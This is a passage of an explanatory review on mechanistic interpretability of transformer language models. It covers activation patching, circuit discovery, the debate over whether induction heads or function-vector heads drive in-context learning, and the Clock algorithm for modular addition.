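# From toy models to real language models: how causal interpretability has been scaled up in practice

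## What does it take to carry an explanation from a toy model to a real one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down the steps the network follows. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

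Toy models are small networks, or networks trained on a single artificial task, which researchers choose because a person can analyse them nearly completely. Researchers always hoped to move on to larger ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied language models of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, because they wanted patterns to look for later in larger models. How far such patterns hold is an empirical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what is inside a language model and how to test a claim about it.

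### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), which its layers then update one after another. The vector at each token position, as it passes through the layers, is called the residual stream.

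Each layer holds two kinds of part. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and in these models only from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately through a layer of neurons. Both kinds read from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

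stream after layer L = token's starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. To write more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

This sum makes transformers comparatively easy to analyse. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream unless some later part cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed layer 9 directly, and a researcher can ask what each part contributed. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021 were simpler than the transformer described here. They left out MLP layers, because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work. They also ignored biases and layer normalisation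 (a rescaling step), which they thought mattered much less.

### Present in the network, or used by it?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network represents verb tense. They can check by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the tense from the network's internal activations. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not rely on it.

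In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran an experiment to show why that does not follow. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the same type of network fell to about 61%.

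Those were older and smaller networks, but the same gap appears in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes directions inside Qwen3 14B from which a probe can recover how concepts nest, but these directions only weakly control which word the model predicts. Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain activations changed the count, even though a probe could extract little about the count from them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recommend using probes to generate hypotheses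 and interventions to confirm them.

### Changing one thing inside the model

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see whether the behaviour suffers. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. The rest of the network may never receive that value in normal use, so any damage may come from the unusual input rather than from the lost information. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is gentler, but the average can also be unrealistic. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, a point that no real input produces.

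Activation patching avoids much of this by inserting a value that the model itself computed on another input. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two short sentences. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it predicts "Paris". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the residual stream at "Tower" in layer 20.
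2. Run the Colosseum sentence untouched and note the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but in layer 20 overwrite the vector at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

The model now answers "Paris", so the vector at that one place carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer, which no probe could have shown. The result does not establish that the information sits only there, or that the same place matters for other pairs of sentences. It also does not identify which parts of the model produced that information, because the saved vector already contains whatever the first twenty layers added at "Tower". To find those parts, a researcher has to repeat the swap over many layers, positions and components, and over many prompts.

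A sweep like that needs a number for each swap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of a component as

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output. A common choice is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. To take invented figures, if "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the normal run and trails it by 1 in the patched run, the effect is 5. A component that raises the scores of all cities equally drops out of the subtraction, which is the point of using a difference.

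The choice of contrasting sentence determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds those that register the language. The experiment misses any component that responds identically to the original and contrasting sentences, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

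The result also depends on the direction of patching. A researcher can test whether a component is sufficient by putting its activations from a normal run into a corrupted one and checking whether the answer is restored (denoising), or test whether it is necessary by putting corrupted activations into a normal run and checking whether the answer breaks (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logic example to show that the two tests can disagree. If a later component needs both A and B, corrupting A breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A fixes the answer, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Real models contain both arrangements, so a researcher who patches in only one direction may miss much of the mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tests on models of up to 6 billion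 parameters, which show that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting the input can also change the conclusion.

### Circuits in the wild

Researchers use these tools mostly to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the candidates are 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the connections among them.

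Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Interpretability in the Wild* that earlier work had mostly explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models "with broad strokes". They wanted a detailed account of a natural behaviour in a model that nobody had built to be easy to interpret, and they looked for one in GPT-2 small. "In the wild" refers to this setting and does not imply that the model is large or in everyday use.

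Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the 2021 framework and the patching guide, argued soon afterwards for many more such studies. By his count, perhaps three circuits in language models were then well understood, and he wanted at least twenty. He granted that a hand-picked task in a model of about 100 million parameters is a long way from a frontier system, but argued that researchers had already learned things of general use from this work. For instance, they had found that models contain backup parts that take over when others fail, and that models reuse existing parts for new jobs. They had also been forced to improve their tools. In addition, a well-understood circuit can be used to test less laborious methods, such as probing, whose results are otherwise hard to check.

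The procedure has since become fairly standard. Rai and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues both describe it step by step. With the toy model included, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour that the model performs reliably, and write a set of prompts that bring it out. If the model often fails, there may be no settled mechanism to find. Tasks with a one-token answer and one natural wrong answer are the easiest, because the logit difference then has an obvious meaning.
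2. Form a hypothesis about how a transformer could do the task. A toy model often supplies it. Nanda's advice was to find the smallest model that can do the job and begin there.
3. Locate the components that matter. Researchers usually patch whole residual-stream vectors first, then individual heads and MLP layers, and then single routes between components (path patching).
4. Work out what each component does, by looking at where a head attends, say, or which tokens its output favours. Then design an intervention that would prove the guess wrong.
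5. Test the circuit as a whole. Does it reproduce the full model's behaviour when run alone (faithfulness)? Does it leave out anything important, and does it include parts it could do without?
6. Try it on new prompts and other models.

Published papers make this procedure look tidier than it is. Sharkey and colleagues observe that authors usually present only the final account from step 4, not the repeated failed guesses behind it. They also warn of "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks because they are simple to define and study, so the successes overstate how well the procedure would work on an arbitrary behaviour. The patching evidence is also limited to the prompts in the experiment, so any claim that a finding is general depends heavily on step 6.

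### What exactly carries over

"It scales" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A mechanism carries over if the large model contains parts that do the same job in the same way. The standard candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Similar attention patterns are not enough to show that it carries over; that requires interventions in the large model. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models learn the same algorithm but encode it differently, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge, and find better support for the weak form. Rai and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-2 models in which only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal across versions trained from different random starting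 points. If that is typical, researchers who know which algorithm to look for may still have to locate its parts separately in each model.

A vocabulary is easier to transfer than an explanation. The description of the residual stream as a sum, with heads that move information between positions and MLP layers that process it at each position, fits a large transformer about as well as a small one because it restates the architecture. Its usefulness in a large model is less certain. In GPT-3, the sum has nearly two hundred terms even before anyone splits the attention layers into heads, and half of them come from the MLP layers, which the first toy models left out.

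A method such as patching is hard to check on a pretrained model. On a toy model, a researcher can compare the method's output with a mechanism already known from other evidence, but a pretrained model has no such known mechanism. Failure on the toy model is a reason to doubt the method, but a method that succeeds there may still mislead researchers on a network with many more parts and more ways of doing the same thing.

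### Starting from the parts or from the algorithm

The studies also differ in where they begin. Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads that matter, then asked what they do. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) first wrote down several simple algorithms that would solve a task. They then searched for each algorithm's variables in the activations of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. Their search tool extends distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in activation space carry a proposed variable.

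Starting from components can reveal unexpected algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues note that a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) used a Fourier method that its investigators understood only in retrospect and that probably nobody would have proposed beforehand. But heads and neurons may be the wrong units, since many of them serve several unrelated functions. Starting from an algorithm avoids this problem, because the search can find a variable even if it is spread over many neurons. However, the search finds only what someone has proposed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when no match turns up, the search itself may be at fault. The number of possible matches also grows exponentially with the size of the model, which helps explain why earlier work of this kind had used only small networks tuned for a single task.

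The contrast is only partial, because even a study that starts from components begins with a task that a human defined, and so with a human idea of what the model is doing. The main cases divide as follows.

| Model | Size | Task | Method | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only toy transformers | at most 2 layers | continuing repeated sequences | direct analysis of the weights | 2021 |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 1 layer | modular addition | analysis of weights and activations, ablation | 2023 |
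| GPT-2 small | 12 layers, about 100 million parameters | identifying the indirect object of a sentence | path patching, ablation | 2022 |
| Alpaca | 32 layers, 7 billion parameters | judging whether a price lies in a given range | an extension of DAS | 2023 |
| Toy language model | 1 layer | none fixed in advance | learned features in place of neurons | 2023 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 layers, about 100 million parameters | indirect objects, among others | automated circuit search | 2023 |

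## How do induction heads work, and do they explain in-context learning in large models?

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in a two-layer transformer small enough that they could trace its computation through the weights. Three months later, many of the same researchers proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is the ability of language models to predict text better the more of it they have already processed, even though their weights stay fixed.

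The account of how induction heads work has held up well, but the claim that they explain in-context learning in large models has held up less well. How much less depends on what one counts as in-context learning.

### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

The simplest of the attention-only toy models has no layers at all. Write t for the current token, as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. One matrix, W_E, turns the token into a vector, and another, W_U, turns the final vector into logits. With nothing in between,

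logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with one number for every pair of tokens. A model that computes only this product predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is store bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another in the training text. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Now add one attention layer. At each position i, an attention head computes a weight A_ij for every position j up to and including i, and these weights sum to 1. It multiplies the vector x_j at each of those positions by two matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the weighted total to the residual stream at position i:

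head output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The final vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads. Applying W_U to that sum, and writing each x_j as W_E t_j, gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. This rewriting is the path expansion. The first term is the direct path, in which a token's vector goes straight to the output, and it is the same kind of table as in the model with no layers. Each head then contributes one term of its own. Heads in the same layer do not feed each other, so a researcher can study the terms separately and add up their effects. An MLP layer would block the expansion, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function that nobody can simply multiply through.

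Each head's term contains two tables that do different jobs. The attention weights come from scores, which in a one-layer model are

score_ij = (W_Q W_E t_i) · (W_K W_E t_j)

The matrix W_Q turns the current token into a query, W_K turns an earlier token into a key, and the score is high when query and key match. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying out the formula gives a table with one number for each pair of tokens. This table is the QK circuit (for query and key), and it determines where the head attends. The bracketed product in the path expansion, W_U W_O W_V W_E, is the OV circuit (for output and value). It determines how attending to a given token changes the score of every possible next token.

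These formulas leave out position, which different transformers encode differently. Some heads attend almost entirely by position, for instance to the previous token, and these heads will be important below.

To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to save its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in how the model computes the attention weights.

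### Skip-trigrams, and why the equivalence fails

Together, the two tables link an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, written A ... B C. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that can be read from the weights.

The tables explain some odd errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep ... in" and of "bay" after "keep ... at". The QK circuit pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV circuit pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Nothing links "in" to "mind", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this type in their models' weights. They also found that most heads mainly copy. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model raised the scores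 of the tokens they attended to, usually at places where those tokens could plausibly come next.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, because the algorithm is understood but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

As a mathematical claim, however, the equivalence with skip-trigrams is false. A language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, is a counterexample. The task is to predict the letter after Q. A set of skip-trigrams adds one number for the first letter to another for the second, and predicts T if the total is positive and F if it is negative. To get all four strings right, A+C and B+D must be positive, while A+D and B+C must be negative. But each pair of totals adds up to A+B+C+D, which cannot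 be both positive and negative.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. The first head attends to B whenever B is present, and then writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to the second letter and writes T for C or F for D. The second head works the same way, except that it writes nothing when A is present, and otherwise writes F for C or T for D. This works because attention weights sum to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The effect of one entry in the table therefore depends on which other tokens are in the text.

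The usual defence is that "skip-trigram" only names a pair of entries in the two tables, and that skip-trigrams compete for attention. Similarly, a table of how strongly proteins bind to a target is correct even though a strong binder can block a weak one. Elhage and colleagues had also noted in passing that the attention weights depend on all the earlier tokens. The path expansion is still exact for these simplified models, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour from individual entries without knowing which tokens tend to occur together. In informal checks, bigrams and skip-trigrams described trained one-layer language models fairly well but not excellently.

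### How two heads make an induction head

In a model with a second layer, a layer-2 head can use the output of layer-1 heads. It reads the residual stream through W_Q, W_K and W_V, and a layer-1 head's output can enter through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. The first two change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In the small two-layer model they analyzed, K-composition was the important kind, and it produced the induction head.

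If each word and the full stop is one token, the invented text "Mrs Orlov waved. Mrs" has tokens at positions 1 to 5. It follows the pattern A B ... A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Orlov". The model predicts the next token, "Orlov", as follows.

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. At position 2, the stream now records both that the token is "Orlov" and that the token before it was "Mrs".
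2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, "Mrs". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so each key describes the token before that position. Only the key at position 2 matches "Mrs".
3. The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token found there and raises the logit of "Orlov".

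If there is no earlier "Mrs", the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

One layer is not enough, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it. In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 could describe only "Orlov", so a query for "whatever followed Mrs" would have nothing to match. The nearest substitute is a head that attends from "Mrs" to earlier tokens that often follow "Mrs" in the training data. That would work for a common surname but not for a string that never followed "Mrs" in training. *Attention with Markov* reports the same divide in transformers trained on simpler data, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently formed induction heads, while single-layer models could not and often got stuck predicting each symbol by its overall frequency.

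To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of English could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. The account predicts that an induction head's QK circuit matches identical tokens and its OV circuit copies tokens, and both properties should produce mostly positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own scores. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both circuits.

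A software bug had affected the paper's diagram of which heads feed which, and a later correction showed more composition than first reported. Two of the induction heads also relied on a layer-1 head that attends to the last several tokens, not only the previous one. So even in this tiny model, the mechanism is slightly more complex than the two-head account.

### The case for induction heads in large models

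Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then asked, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, whether these heads explain in-context learning in general. They analysed 34 transformers at many points in training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. The models included small transformers with one to six layers, both with and without MLPs, and a series of full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

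Reading the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). This definition allows mechanisms other than the one found in the two-layer model, and they saw evidence in GPT-2 of one that uses positions. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Induction heads also play an unexpected role in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects.

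They needed a single number for in-context learning as well, and chose

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

averaged over many texts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a token, so a more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens of context. After training, the difference was about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

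The first of their six arguments concerns timing. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. The one-layer model had no phase change, no induction heads and little in-context learning. On a passage from *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing later appearances of "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect, because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

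Timing alone cannot show which change caused which. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" points out that models might learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The paper also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model across training, so events that happened at different times could seem simultaneous.

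For the second argument they changed the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number that mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1), with s between 0 and 1

This does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models should now go through it, and they did. Two-layer models went through it earlier than before. The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce the phase change in a small model, but it provides little evidence about the other mechanisms that a large model has room for.

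The third and strongest argument came from ablation. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for nearly all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLP layers also impaired in-context learning, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats this as only suggestive evidence that induction is the main mechanism, because some in-context learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together. The paper has no ablations for the full-scale models.

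The other three arguments extend the case to large models by example and analogy. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, some heads met the strict definition on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One of them, in layer 7, attended to the corresponding word in a translation of the same sentence. Another worked on invented lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number stands for the combination of categories. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make it plausible that induction covers more than literal repetition, although they were hand-picked. The fifth argument is that the known mechanism could generalise this way if it matched abstract features instead of identical tokens. The sixth is that the measured curves look alike from the smallest models to the largest, so the simplest explanation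 is that the mechanism is the same.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, taking the strongest argument for each case:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

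Much of the later literature treated induction heads as the established explanation, which goes further than the bottom right cell of this table.

### Function-vector heads

Work on few-shot prompts identified a competing mechanism. These prompts give the model several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and then a new case to complete. Two research groups independently found that certain attention heads carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples often makes the model perform the task.

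Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads they used a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and record a head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
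3. Run the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the saved average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Heads that produce a large average rise across tasks count as function-vector heads. An induction head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the right token in a repeated random sequence.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Still, in most models, a typical head in either group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

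That correlation complicates any ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. But the more heads they removed, the more function-vector heads were among them. So they repeated the experiment and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations was wider in larger models. They averaged accuracy over 19 language tasks, with 100 prompts each, and had used none of these tasks to identify the function-vector heads.

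In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. This complicates the argument from continuity, because induction heads contribute less to few-shot learning as models grow, even though they exist at every size and their scores on the repetition test change little. Olsson and colleagues had warned that extrapolating over several orders of magnitude was risky.

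The function-vector account has gaps too. Llama 2, the only model in the study from outside the Pythia and GPT-2 families, had unusually low function-vector scores, and in one Pythia model adding the function vector did not restore performance on shuffled prompts. Ablations that spare the heads scoring highly on both measures also do not show which of those heads' two behaviours makes them useful. The ablations are better evidence of which heads few-shot prompting depends on than of how those heads work.

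### Two definitions, two answers

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflicting results mainly to the use of "in-context learning" for both few-shot accuracy and the score used by Olsson and colleagues. When they measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 in the same models, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as model size increased.

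Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three newer models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the loss-based score. The first model was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second grew from four layers to 36 during training by duplicating blocks of its own layers, and the third passed its activations through one block of eight layers twice.

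Their measurements at each token position help explain why. Removing function-vector heads made predictions worse early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level, whereas the damage from removing induction heads grew as the text went on. A score that subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another changes only if the damage differs between the two. Suppose an ablation adds 0.3 nats of loss at both token 50 and token 500. The model is clearly worse, but its score is the same. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function-vector heads harmed even late predictions more than removing induction heads did, yet induction heads mattered more by the loss-based score.

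Olsson and colleagues had already found in 2022 that, after the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better throughout the text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the first token used to calculate the score. Because the score is so similar for both models, it cannot be measuring the ability to learn new tasks from a prompt, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

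Induction heads seem indispensable on tasks that consist of repetition. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on random tokens arranged in recurring chunks. The chunks contained the same tokens in different orders, so c might come before a in one chunk and before b in another. A head that attended to every token that had followed c would therefore fail. Setting all the induction heads to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

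They also found how some induction heads choose between several earlier matches. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they removed a head that attends one token back, in the layer just before a particular induction head. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. The removed head had apparently been passing on information about the wider context as well as the previous token. In ordinary text, one of these more selective heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" after "San", in a passage where "Antonio" made sense. This is good evidence that induction in large models goes beyond literal copying. The task used repeated sequences, though, so it has little bearing on whether a model needs induction heads to learn from a handful of examples.

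How well the original claim holds up therefore depends on how in-context learning is measured. For few-shot accuracy, the ablations are evidence against induction heads being the main mechanism in ordinary models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For the drop in loss later in a text, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models tested, but this doesn't show that they account for the majority of in-context learning. The results also depended on the overlap between the two kinds of head, the size of the model, and how the model acquired its depth. Kapl and colleagues found that removing larger numbers of induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in models with duplicated or reused layers than in the ordinary transformer. In the model that grew, most of the strongest induction heads were copies of two heads from its original four layers.

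### What induction heads contribute during training

Induction heads could still matter for few-shot learning if models need them to develop the more effective function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training, while accuracy also kept improving. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. They saw no head make the opposite change.

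Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn the simple induction mechanism first, as a stepping stone, and that some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads. Alternatively, these heads might combine induction with something else, and their induction scores might fall only because they divide their attention among more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits less well, since function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone account does not explain.

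If induction is a stepping stone, encouraging it early might produce better few-shot learners. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on natural text alone or on natural text mixed with short artificial snippets, in which 20 random tokens appear and then repeat. The snippets were frequent at first and faded out during training, and all models of a given size used the same amount of compute.

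In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network with the best mixture, and there were slightly more of them, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, average scores on standard benchmarks were again almost identical (24.2 for natural text and 24.3 for the best mixture), but the model trained on natural text was clearly better on simple function-style tasks. This last result is hard to interpret. The natural-text model also had earlier and higher peaks of induction activity at this size, so the result doesn't show that induction can increase without improving ability. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and every model trained on them was worse at predicting ordinary text.

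Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the change in accuracy on the function-style tasks:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With repeated snippets: induction heads removed | With repeated snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
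| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz infer that the snippets produced redundant copies of the mechanism, so losing a few heads mattered less. They conclude that strong signs of a mechanism do not show that a model relies on it. The drops do not clearly rebut Yin and Steinhardt, because the only comparison was with removing random heads, and some of the induction heads removed may also have carried function vectors. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests that the results are noisy.

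The experiment is therefore evidence against the simple idea that more induction early in training improves few-shot learning, at least in models this small and with snippets this crude. It does not show whether function-vector heads could form without induction heads before them. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this more directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

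## Does a small network trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or several?

The dispute over induction heads is about large models. With modular addition, researchers disagree about the toy model itself.

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a number p, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers, each as a token with its own learned vector (its embedding), and picks one of p possible answers. There are only p² pairs of inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

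The task also became a standard test case for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one-layer transformers that had grokked modular addition and found that the networks used trigonometry, in what later became known as the Clock algorithm.

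### The Clock algorithm

The network's embeddings place the numbers around a circle. With twelve numbers in order, neighbours are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

A network works with coordinates, so it has to add the angles indirectly. Write w for the angle between consecutive numbers. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the sum follows from two identities:

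cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 6, the two points are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0), and the identities give (0.5, 0.866), which is the point at 60°. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how well its point lines up with this one:

Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the correct answer 2, 0.866 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

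Both identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, cannot do this directly. Attention can, because a head's output is an attention weight times a vector, and the weight and vector can both depend on the tokens. In the Clock account, attention therefore does the multiplication.

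With a larger modulus, one circle separates the answers poorly. If 59 numbers sit in order around a circle, a candidate one step away from the right answer scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers sit k steps apart, so w = 360° × k/59. At k = 17, the same wrong candidate scores −0.24, so adding the scores from both circles separates the right answer more clearly.

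### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) also trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention weights, fixed in advance. The attention layer could therefore only add information from the two tokens, not multiply it. The network still learned the task perfectly.

1. Place both numbers on the circle, as in the Clock.
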